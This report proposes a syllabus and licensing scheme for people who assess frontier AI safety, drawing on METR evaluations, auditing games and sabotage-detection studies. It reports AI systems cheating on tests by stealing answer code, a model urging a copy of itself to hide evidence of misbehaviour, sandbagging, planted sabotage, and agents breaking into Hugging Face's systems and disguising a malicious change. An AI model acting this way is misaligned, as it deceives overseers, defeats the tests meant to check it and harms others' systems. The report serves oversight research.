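Examiners have good sources on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed borrowing them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the distinguishing features of safety cases in those industries, including an explicit argument structure, an assessment of how much confidence the argument deserves, and updates throughout the system's life. The University of York defines an "assurance deficit" as a specific uncertainty caused by a lack of knowledge or information. A candidate could read a safety case and list its assurance deficits, then practise "right-scaling", which means weakening a conclusion until the available evidence supports it. The term comes from *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*.

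Specialists disagree about how firm a conclusion can be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often state the main claim as a yes-or-no answer, such as whether deployment poses unacceptable risk, when the evidence may not support one. An assessor would then have to judge how confident to be in the claim, which is harder to examine than a verdict.

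Experts also disagree about whether safety cases will make frontier AI much safer. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* reports that sceptics fear safety cases will give false assurance, and that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may reason towards the answer they want. Assessors are well placed to correct for that bias if their training requires them to write the strongest case against a claim before judging it.

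### Training models and drawing out their abilities

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text to predict text, then use feedback and rewards to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and completes tasks. An assessor needs to know how each stage can produce a misleading result. For example, if training rewards a model for passing software tests, it may learn to make the tests pass without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. An assessor does not need to be able to train a model, just as a railway assessor need not be able to perform every technique under review.

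Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities. Methods include writing good prompts, providing tools, allowing several attempts and building a harness, the software that lets a model act step by step. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should choose their own elicitation methods and check that the system they test matches the one customers use. A candidate could study test design in the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* and in METR's published evaluations.

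There is no agreed rule for when elicitation is sufficient. Testers can show that they tried hard, but not that a better prompt would have drawn nothing more out of the model. The developer has extra reason to stop early, since each further attempt can only raise the estimate of a dangerous ability. An assessor should ask how much scores rose during the last round of elicitation. If they were still rising when testing stopped, the final score is probably too low.

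### Statistics, and three figures for one model

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows why assessors need statistics. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length means the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

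METR fits a curve to the results, of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

Sol cheated, and its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR (2026) scored those attempts. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness.

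Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at day-long tasks, succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate is 30% and its horizon is shorter than a day. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than a day. If the testers discard the four attempts that involved cheating, the model succeeded in three of the remaining six, so the rate is 50% and the horizon is exactly a day.

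| Treatment of cheating | Sol's time horizon (95% interval) | A claim someone might rest on it | What an assessor would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Other models are already more capable, so this one adds little risk | Could the model have done the work honestly? How much cheating went undetected and counted as success? |
| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | This is the fairest estimate, because it ignores the disputed attempts | Which tasks lost their data? Did the model cheat mostly where it would have failed? |
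| Success | Over 270 hours | The model can do weeks of work on its own | Does finding the answer key show the ability to do the work? Do any tasks last that long? |

The first row requires knowledge of elicitation, because METR thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. If Sol took a shortcut on a task it could have completed, scoring the attempt as a failure understates its ability. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore be less reassuring than it sounds, even though Transformer notes that it puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, two Anthropic models. Missed cheating overstates Sol's ability, because METR then records a success.

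To interpret the 71-hour figure, an assessor needs to understand missing data. Discarding attempts gives a fair estimate only if the discarded ones resemble the rest, and METR says that it was left with no data for several informative long tasks. The estimate is also very uncertain, which an assessor who saw only "71 hours" would not know. The upper limit of its interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work and nearly 900 times the lower limit. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, with an upper limit less than five times the lower.

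The third figure lies far beyond the longest task in the suite, so it depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. How an assessor should score cheating also depends on the field of harm. Stealing the answers in a programming test shows nothing about whether the model can write the program, but in an assessment of cyber risk, breaking out of the intended task is itself evidence of a dangerous skill, and an assessor who marked it as a failure would discard the most relevant result.

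The cautious estimate of a model's ability can depend on what the estimate is for. A customer who wants to know how much honest work a model can do should prefer the lowest figure, but someone who wants assurance that the model is not dangerous should worry about the highest plausible figure, because an underestimate would make the model seem safer than it is. METR's standard method is reasonable for measuring useful work, but anyone who cites its result as evidence of safety should have to explain why an understatement would not matter.

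METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and on the long-term trend in AI, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. An assessor asked to accept that conclusion would want to know whether cheating had affected the other scores too. The trend is weaker evidence, because one purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it has departed from the trend.

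### Models that can recognise a test

Unlike a signal relay, a language model may change its behaviour in response to signs that it is being tested. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors and companies to look for behaviours that can invalidate a result, including training too closely on known tests and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to avoid crossing a safety threshold.

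An assessor must be able to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use, make a test more or less realistic to see whether the results change, and notice when a model does unusually badly on dangerous tasks but well on similar harmless ones. They should also know how to plant "canary" data, which is distinctive text in a private test that helps them find out later whether a company trained a model on that test. Auditing games would let candidates practise on models whose flaws the examiner already knows.

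METR's report also contains an argument that would make a good examination question. OpenAI told METR about incidents during its own use of models, including attempts by a model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found the discovery reassuring because OpenAI had monitored its internal use of models widely, had not trained the model to hide its reasoning and had shared what it found. METR reasoned that if these methods caught overt misbehaviour, they would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

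The last step is the weak one. Monitoring that catches a careless model may miss one that takes care to avoid detection. METR says that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because the model could have learned to hide them. But then either many faults or few could be cause for concern. To avoid reading every result as confirmation, an assessor can write down in advance which findings would count against the claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, which they call pre-registration.

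### Written reasoning and internal evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. OpenAI has asked Apollo Research to assess whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable, so assessors already face claims based on this kind of evidence. They need to be able to read long transcripts, tell a plan from a passing remark, and establish whether they are reading raw reasoning or an edited summary. METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning.

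Assessors must also know how the developer used those transcripts in training. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. METR therefore counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company had not trained its model this way. Assessors need evidence of this from training records, because the transcripts would look clean whether the model had no bad intentions or had learned not to write them down.

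Another source of evidence is the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can train a detector on examples where they know that a model is lying, then run it on new cases. A detector that works on lies the researchers requested may fail on lies a model tells without being asked to, and they have few confirmed examples of unrequested lies to test it on. The York body of knowledge lists guidance on setting requirements for interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, and on evaluating interpretability methods. METR's list of what OpenAI provided for Sol does not include access to internal activity, so outside assessors may not always be able to use these methods.

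Finding a plan to deceive in a transcript is strong evidence that something is wrong, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a model may not write down everything that influences its answer. How much weaker is one of the main open questions in the field, and a syllabus should say so.

### Safeguards, security and the field of harm

Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, adding filters that block certain answers, and watching for suspicious accounts. They also have to stop thieves from copying the model. An assessor of these measures has to think like an attacker. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should test safeguards under strong adversarial pressure, since a filter that stops casual users may do little against someone who spends a week trying to get around it.

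Penetration testing already has examinations, professional titles and experienced practitioners, so a syllabus can borrow much of this part. It would have to add attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning the data a model learns from. If a separate firm tests the company's ordinary security, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see its findings, so that neither assumes the other has covered the area in between. How much testing is enough remains unresolved. Testers can report the hours they spent and what they found, but they can only guess how many hours a determined criminal would spend.

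Knowledge of the harm itself is what a general AI expert is most likely to lack. A biologist can tell whether a test covers the steps that stop people in practice or only textbook facts, and a security specialist can tell a real attack from a classroom exercise. The EU code already accepts relevant research or applied work as evidence of such knowledge. The harms extend beyond weapons and hacking. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, and the Turing Institute thinks auditors should be able to evaluate effects on society. A psychologist may be more useful than a programmer for assessing those risks.

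This part cannot be fully public. Brundage and colleagues warn that in biosecurity even test questions and answer keys may contain information that should not circulate widely. CyBOK and the York body of knowledge are open to anyone, but examiners in subjects like biosecurity would need a restricted syllabus and cleared candidates. That would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the examination is any good. People also disagree about how to translate a test score into a level of real danger, because nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question.

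### The developer, the law and the assessor's conduct

Assessors who test only the model can miss risks in the company around it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", judging one component and treating the result as a judgement on the whole. A model that customers never see can still do harm if employees use it widely. An assessor should therefore be able to interview staff, read records of release decisions, trace who can override a safety team, and compare the company's public statements with its private documents.

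Safety engineers and financial auditors have long done this, so examiners could draw on their standards. One useful rule from financial auditing, described by Brundage and colleagues, is that the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access to evidence without a good reason.

The main dispute is over how much access assessors need. Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels" and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI developers, welcomes outside assessment "in appropriate contexts" and says the right mix of checks depends on factors like how close a model is to a dangerous threshold and what expertise the company has. The developer usually makes the first estimate of how close the model is, so an assessor should know how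 to challenge it. METR says outsiders cannot tell from ordinary pre-release testing whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

The legal part of the syllabus would cover the duties described in the last section, confidentiality agreements and whistleblower protection. Conduct matters at least as much. METR assessed Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result and that both sides understood the review to be about secrets. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". This disclosure is a good model for candidates because it lets readers judge how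 far they can rely on the work.

Many experts also hold shares in the companies they might assess. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, and would let recent employees work only as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns against people acting as both auditor and consultant, and the ISA Working Group's code also guards against this. Stricter rules would shrink an already small pool of assessors, and there is no agreement on how strict they should be or on who should pay for audits if developers do not.

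### What the IET framework covers

Much of this syllabus fits under the technical, behavioural and knowledge headings that the ISA Working Group uses for safety assessors.

| Part of the syllabus | Closest category in the framework | What has no counterpart there |
|---|---|---|
| Safety arguments | Technical: assessing safety cases and evidence | Little |
| Training and elicitation | Knowledge: the technology | Drawing out abilities that no one specified |
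| Statistics | Technical: risk assessment | Scoring a system that cheats |
| Behaviour under test | None | The whole part |
| Written reasoning and internals | Knowledge: the technology, in part | Weighing a system's own account of its reasoning |
| Safeguards and security | Knowledge: neighbouring disciplines, which do not include security | Attackers who adapt to the safeguards |
| Field of harm | Knowledge: the application area | Deliberate misuse, in fields outside engineering |
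| Developer's organisation | Technical: process audits; behavioural: interviewing | Risks from using a model inside the company |
| Law and conduct | Knowledge: law and standards; behavioural: integrity and independence | Little, though the laws are new |

Safety arguments and conduct, the two parts that fit almost completely, are also the easiest to teach from existing sources. The part on behaviour under test has no equivalent, though the framework does expect assessors to be good at getting information from people and to check what people tell them against observations and records. An assessor of frontier AI needs to do the same with the system itself.

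Safety engineers have had to learn a large new subject before, when control software arrived in the 1990s. *Skills for Assuring the Safe Adoption of Emerging Technology* describes this as the last major disruption to their methods and says it forced them to rethink what counted as good practice. Software engineers could write down what a program was supposed to do and check the code against it, but developers of frontier models have no complete specification of that kind. Experience of assessing software would therefore help a new assessor of frontier AI with the safety argument, but much less with the tests.

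No one is likely to master all nine parts, and Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to bring in specialists. The lead assessor would still need to know enough statistics to see the weakness in a figure such as 71 hours, and enough about how models behave under test to doubt a clean result. Otherwise, they would be relying on specialists as Network Rail relied on its assessor.

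## How a licence for AI assessors could be examined, limited and renewed

Besides a syllabus, a licence needs rules on who holds it, which work it covers, how candidates earn it and when it ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend tiered accreditation, and California's agency must write criteria for organisations by 2028, but nobody seems to have published a design for examining individual assessors of frontier AI. The scheme proposed here combines parts of the railway and penetration testing schemes with lessons from recent experiments on auditors, and no one has tried it.

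### A person, a team or an organisation

A personal licence stays with its holder between employers, and the issuer can withdraw it from someone who does careless work. It also stops a large firm from winning business on the reputation of two specialists and then sending somebody else. But hardly anyone will know all nine parts of the syllabus, and there is some evidence that several assessors find more problems than one assessor does.

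Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, gave auditors the complete records of research projects, some of which a researcher had deliberately sabotaged, and asked them to find the flaws. A single auditor earned 21.9% of the available marks on average. Taking the better of two auditors' answers on each flaw raised the score to 33.9%, and pooling the answers of everyone who had audited a record (three to six people) raised it to 47.0%. Real teams would probably gain less, because this calculation assumes that someone can tell which conflicting answer is right.

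Licensing a team would be awkward, since the team changes whenever a member takes another job. Licensing only the organisation would give little assurance about the individual assessors it sends. But some risks come from the organisation. METR (2026) disclosed in August that a fault in one of its own apps, written largely by AI, had silently switched off the login check and left a system open to the public internet for several days. An attacker took credentials from the system and, over three weeks, used up about $600,000 worth of credits that a model developer had given METR free. An inspection of the organisation's security might have prevented this, but an examination in statistics or safety arguments would not have.

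The proposal is therefore to license individuals for particular tasks and to approve organisations for security, independence and finances, much as CHECK does for penetration testing. The lead assessor would justify the team's overall competence in writing for each job, as the ISA Working Group already asks, and the team itself would not need a licence.

### Which tasks need a licence

Running a test, checking someone else's test, judging a whole safety argument and leading an assessment are different abilities. The IRSE would probably give each its own category, and Rae's criticism of the IET criteria also supports separating them. The difficulty is that the IRSE has nearly 6,000 licence holders across its 51 categories, while the people who assess frontier models for a living may number in the hundreds at most. If each of the four tasks had a separate version for each of the six specialties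 that Brundage and colleagues list, there would be 24 licences, some with only two or three holders, who would have to examine each other.

A smaller set would do for a start:

| Task | What the assessor answers for | Proposed licence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Drawing out a model's abilities and recording the results honestly | None at first; works under a licensed checker | The checker's review |
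| Checking tests | Whether a test could have found what it was looking for | Yes, with endorsements for fields such as biosecurity | Proficiency test and practical exercise |
| Judging the argument | Whether all the evidence together supports the safety claim | Yes | Safety cases with planted flaws, and an interview |
| Leading an assessment | Scope, the team's competence and the final report | Yes, for people who already hold one of the two licences above | Work record, referees and an interview |

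Letting people run tests without a licence helps newcomers and academics gain experience. But the results of a lazy attempt to draw out a model's abilities can look much like those of a thorough one. Checkers would therefore have to repeat a sample of the tests themselves, so their exam should include running a test.

### What a work record can prove

Records of past work seldom show whether an assessor judged correctly, and claims about AI models are hard to check this way. If an assessor accepts that a model does not hide its intentions and nothing bad happens in the next two years, the assessor may have been right. But the model may also have had hidden intentions and no opportunity to act on them, or have acted on them without anyone noticing.

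Incidents do reveal some outcomes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed what the agents did. But the investigators already knew that an attack had happened. Their report is good evidence that they can reconstruct complicated events and identify what the evidence doesn't show, but not that they would have judged the models correctly before the attack.

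A work record can show an assessor's conduct, such as what they disclosed, which questions they kept open and how they described their own mistakes. METR's investigators, for instance, reported that they took some time to notice that an early draft figure left out a large amount of data. A candidate whose logbook contains entries like that deserves more credit than one with a spotless record. To test whether a candidate can find hidden problems, though, examiners need cases where they know the answer and the candidate doesn't.

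### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team builds a known flaw into an AI model and another tries to find it. In one such game, from Anthropic's 2025 study of hidden objectives, research teams had to uncover a secret goal that the company had trained into a model. Later that year, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI agent solved the same game 13% of the time, or 42% when many copies worked in parallel and combined their findings.

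The game's weakness as an examination is that once an auditor knows a model's secret goal, that model can't be used to test them again, and soon can't be used to test their colleagues. Human auditors also vary in skill, and Anthropic called recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results "near-impossible". Partly for these reasons, Anthropic turned to AI auditors, which help to compare auditing tools but not to license people.

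The UK AI Security Institute and its partners set a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two that performed below their ability on some tests and three that were honest. Two of the honest models had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the underperformers. To win, it had to put at least 90% probability on each underperformer and no more than 50% on each honest model, and a referee had to rate its evidence at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

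In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one model out of five correctly, suspecting all three honest models and concluding that one of the two underperformers was "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase it had 80 more hours and could train the models, which helped it catch the underperformer it had missed. But it wrongly cleared the other underperformer and finished with two out of five, while tossing a coin for each model would have scored two and a half on average.

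The team had developed most of its detection methods before the clock started, so the result probably reflects the difficulty of the problem more than the team's competence. By comparison, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Anthropic tested its own auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. One researcher, helped by an automated auditor, identified all five correctly within two hours. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their actions, and one saboteur wrote about its hidden goal in its reasoning.

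An examiner could therefore pass or fail almost any candidate by adjusting how well the models' flaws are hidden, so a licensing body would have to calibrate each set of models on people whose ability it had measured in some other way. Luck also matters a lot in small games. Someone guessing would get five out of five about one time in 32. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (five of them from a trial game) and a single blue team give no basis for statistical guarantees.

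Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released a larger bank of 56 models in *AuditBench*. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and does not admit to it when asked. The team tested an AI investigator on all of them and counted it as successful if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool. With that tool, it found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models that had learned it from documents describing it. The tool's advantage largely disappeared for models that had learned the behaviour from examples and had also had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

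Because the AuditBench models are public, candidates can practise on them, but an examiner could not use them as a secret test. The examiner would also need to check that each model clearly shows its planted behaviour, or candidates might fail for missing a flaw that was barely there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened the smaller AuditBench models in this way before trying out a new auditing method, and used seven of them.

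### A test of human auditors

The sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues comes closest to a proficiency test for people, though its purpose was to measure how hard sabotage is to detect. Its 25 auditors, who had varying experience of machine learning and AI safety, completed 104 audits of 22 research records, ten honest and twelve sabotaged. Each auditor spent up to 90 minutes of active work on a record, with AI assistance and unlimited computing for rerunning experiments. They knew that half of the records, on average, would be sabotaged. They then estimated how likely sabotage was and made five guesses about how the researcher had done it.

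The median probability of sabotage that auditors gave was 54% for sabotaged records and 40% for honest ones. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of each kind, the sabotaged record would have the higher figure about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainty interval runs from 37% to 77%, so the auditors may have been no better than chance. They fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have, and for 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor made even a partial identification.

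With a threshold that caught 51% of the sabotaged records, auditors also flagged 31% of the honest ones. False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the laboratory, where sabotage should be rarer. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of research projects were sabotaged, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

One researcher created all the sabotage, so the result may partly reflect that person's talent. According to the study, auditors with more experience of AI safety research might also do significantly better, which is worth testing before anyone makes experience a basis for a licence. The result is still the best available estimate of how people perform on such a task, and it is very low. A candidate who finds 17% of the flaws in cases this hard would almost certainly miss any respectable pass mark, so a licensing body that kept to one would license practically nobody.

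Examiners could instead follow other fields and set easier cases, which most good assessors solve and most weak ones do not. These would still keep out people who cannot spot a faulty comparison or a mismatched conclusion. But the certificate should then state which kinds of flaw the test contained. Otherwise, a client who reads "passed the proficiency test" could assume that the assessor can detect deliberate, well-hidden deception, which the test did not cover.

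### Safety cases with planted flaws

Candidates for the licence to judge whole arguments could review a safety case in which examiners have planted errors. Flawed safety cases are much easier to produce than flawed models, since an examiner can take a sound case and remove a piece of evidence, swap the tested model for a different version, or strengthen the conclusion beyond what the tests support.

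*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) suggests that the exercise would distinguish between candidates. Every practitioner interviewed named review as a way to gain confidence in a case, but only five (26%) described checking step by step whether the premises support each conclusion. Others may do so without mentioning it. Still, some reviewers evidently look at spelling, notation and style, and a planted gap in the reasoning would expose them.

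Examiners can draw realistic errors for a test from two sources. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in an argument, into seven categories. It uses doubts that engineers raised about only six published safety arguments, so a test built on it alone would be narrow. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a frontier AI safety argument, Google DeepMind's case that a model is unable to scheme (pursue hidden goals by deception). Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed the defeaters in every element and then criticised each other's lists. They found an incomplete main claim, badly defined terms, and steps with no stated reason why the evidence supported the conclusion.

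The same procedure would work in an examination. Each candidate would annotate a case, then defend the annotations to an examiner who argues for the developer. The defence matters because the Cambrian assessor found the right question but accepted a poor answer. An examiner could test for this by giving the candidate a reply that only seems relevant.

Marking is difficult because real safety cases contain flaws besides the ones examiners plant. A good candidate may find one that the examiners missed, and a marker using a simple answer key would count it as a false alarm. Two markers should therefore review every unexpected objection and add the valid ones to the key. The sabotage study had a similar problem, because honest research also contained dead ends and questionable choices that looked suspicious.

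### How many flaws, and what pass mark

Suppose that a test contains n planted flaws, the pass mark is m, and a candidate finds each flaw with probability p. The chance of passing is

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from m to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k flaws out of n. For 20 flaws and a pass mark of 17, a candidate who finds 90% of flaws on average has a 19.0% chance of finding exactly 17, 28.5% of finding 18, 27.0% of finding 19 and 12.2% of finding all 20. The candidate's total chance of passing is about 87%.

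| Test | Chance of passing if the candidate finds 90% of flaws | Chance if the candidate finds 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 flaws, all required | 59% | 17% |
| 10 flaws, pass mark 8 | 93% | 38% |
| 20 flaws, pass mark 17 | 87% | 11% |

The ten-flaw test fails fewer good candidates, but it also passes more than a third of those who find only 70% of flaws. Such a candidate has a 76% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so unlimited resits make the test almost worthless. For the 20-flaw test the chance is 29%, which is still high enough to justify limiting resits and using new cases each time.

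A test that counts only the flaws found would reward a candidate who objects to everything. To prevent this, the test could include 20 sound items and fail anyone who wrongly objects to more than three. A candidate who finds 90% of flaws and wrongly objects to 10% of sound items would then pass both halves about 75% of the time, if the two results are independent. A candidate at 70% and 30% would pass about 1% of the time. This standard would keep out nearly all weak candidates, but about a quarter of the good ones would fail at their first attempt.

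Some flaws are harder to find than others, and whether a candidate finds one is related to whether they find another. The formula accounts for neither. In one record in the sabotage study, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw, and none identified the other two major flaws even in part. Flaws within one case are also related, because a candidate who misunderstands the project may miss all of them. An examiner would therefore learn less from 20 flaws spread over four cases than from 20 flaws in 20 cases.

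Time limits how much an exam can test. The sabotaged records contained nearly three flaws each, so 20 flaws would need seven or eight records. If the exam included as many honest records and each took 90 minutes, a candidate would need about 22 hours, or three working days, which is demanding but possible. Testing 20 flawed and 20 honest models the way Taylor and colleagues did would not be feasible. Their blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, so 40 models would take 1,920 hours, more than a year of one person's work.

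The practical choice would be to give most of the marks for written cases and research records, where examiners can set enough items to produce a reliable score, and to include one exercise on a flawed model. In that exercise, examiners would mark the candidate's method and reasoning, as Taylor and colleagues' referee marked the clarity of the evidence, and would not fail anyone merely for a wrong verdict.

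### Who sets the test and who decides

At present each developer judges its own assessors. This is quick and uses knowledge of the work, but a developer can favour agreeable people. A government agency would be more neutral, but California's Government Operations Agency has no special expertise in AI models. A professional body has experience of running registers and hearing complaints, but it would have to find examiners among the people it hopes to license.

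That last problem is the most serious because the field is small. A Redwood Research employee worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and other Redwood staff ran the sabotage study. There is no sign that such people would abuse a licence. But if they wrote the criteria, they would naturally define good assessment as what their organisations already do, and a newcomer might fail for using a different method.

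Economic pressure could also make an examiner hesitate to fail an employee of a company that grants it access. METR writes that its own work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redacting its report on the attack, though it stands by its conclusions.

The proposal here is to divide the work among three groups. A public technical body such as the UK AI Security Institute would build the flawed models and keep them secret, since it has done this before and doesn't sell assessments. A professional body would run the tests and mark them without knowing the candidates' names. A panel with a majority from other professions, such as aviation safety and financial audit, would award and withdraw licences. It should publish how many candidates pass, fail and lose their licences, which the IRSE does not do. The main objection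 is that three bodies cost more than one and can blame each other when something goes wrong.

### How long a licence should last

An IRSE licence lasts ten years with a check at five, but the tools AI assessors use change much faster than that. The auditors in the sabotage study had help from Claude Opus 4.8 and could use any AI agent released by 1 June 2026. By the time Shenoy and colleagues published in November, Claude Fable 5.1 working alone had earned 37.1% of the marks, against 21.9% for the assisted auditors. The difference is not quite statistically significant, but it is a reason to doubt that somebody who learned the job in 2024 and never retrained would still do it well.

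A two-year licence with a proficiency test every year seems about right. Three days of testing a year would take up a little over 1% of an assessor's working time. Assessors' knowledge would go out of date under a much longer licence, and renewing much more often would take scarce people away from assessments. Short terms also favour large organisations, which can pay for training and cover for absent staff, so the scheme would need to keep the fee low for people who work alone.

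One failed test should not end a licence. An assessor who finds 90% of flaws fails the 20-flaw test 13% of the time, and has about an even chance of failing at least once in five annual tests. A better rule would offer a second test with new cases soon after a failure and suspend the licence only if the holder fails that too. In any given year, this rule would suspend the 90% assessor about 2% of the time and one who finds 70% of flaws about 80% of the time.

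Some changes should affect a licence immediately, whatever its expiry date. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's findings should expire as soon as the assumptions behind them stop holding, and that major releases and serious incidents should trigger new reviews. The same idea can apply to assessors' licences. Suppose a licence to check tests depends on assessors being able to read a model's written reasoning. If developers began to sell models that reason in a form humans cannot read, the licence should stop covering those models until its holder has passed a test on them.

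### The first holders, and how many there could be

A new scheme has to choose its first licence holders and their examiners. Texas did this for software engineers by accepting long experience and endorsements, but nobody has 12 years' experience of assessing frontier models. Admitting everyone with a good record of published papers and job titles would be fast and would avoid offending influential people, but it would fix the standard at whatever the founders knew. There is also no good evidence yet that a reputation in the field predicts success at finding hidden flaws.

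A provisional licence would be safer. Applicants would get it for one year, based on their work record and referees, and would agree to take the first proficiency tests. The founding examiners would take them too, on cases written by others. Scores from the first round would be used only to identify cases that were too easy or too hard and to set a fair pass mark. Some well-known people might do badly, but they could take part without risking their careers if the panel published only the overall distribution of scores.

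Nobody seems to have counted the possible candidates. Teams in the field are small. Three people investigated the Hugging Face attack, and six from METR went to Anthropic. More people are willing to try auditing than succeed at it. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) had 71 auditors try to make AI models fail in specified ways, once with an AI assistant built for the task and once without it. Thirty-five never succeeded in either condition. Most attempts of this kind fail, so some of these auditors may have had too few tries, but the result is still a reason not to estimate supply from the number of applicants.

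So the scheme should be voluntary at first. In England, the law could require building inspectors to register because the profession already existed. If Illinois accepted only licensed auditors from January 2028 and there were 20 of them, developers could not obtain the audits the law requires, and legislators would come under pressure to lower the standard. Before licences become mandatory, an insurer or a government department could create demand for them by asking for one licensed person on each assessment, without excluding unlicensed assessors from the market.

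### Cost and access

METR's work on the Hugging Face attack shows how much time and money a serious investigation can take. OpenAI invited the team for two days and then twice more, for six days in all, because the investigators had pointed out gaps in the data. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They analysed this material with AI agents, using about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied free. METR accepts credits but takes no payment for such assessments.

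That is probably more than the IRSE collected in licence fees in all of 2024. Few assessors could pay it themselves, and an assessor who depends on the company under investigation for tools can do only as much as the company allows. OpenAI raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, but it could have refused. It also chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on a California state senator's website, discusses the cost of the investigation alongside the state's plan to certify verifiers.

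Assessors would need access from a developer to build a work record at the highest level, so developers would in effect choose who qualifies. Examiners should therefore accept work on open models and on published incidents as evidence. The cost of the examination would also matter, but written cases are cheap and the AuditBench models are modest in size, so one shared computing service could host the practical exercise and charge every candidate the same.

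A bolder proposal would give licence holders a right of access, so that a developer who must have an audit could not turn away a qualified assessor without giving a reason. This would make the licence more valuable and reduce developers' power over assessors. Developers would object that every extra visitor raises the risk of a leak, and METR's loss of its credentials supports this objection. The right would make sense only for holders who work for an organisation with approved security.

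### Assessors who rely on AI tools

The Hugging Face investigators say that the work would have been infeasible in the time without AI, but that the AI agents they used were often unreliable. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which nobody could check in full, and the investigators had to defer to them to a substantial extent. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have if it had.

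The following incident would make a good examination question. An agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. An AI analyst's summary of the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to look again, its response was that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. A candidate who read only the two analysts' accounts would have concluded that little had happened.

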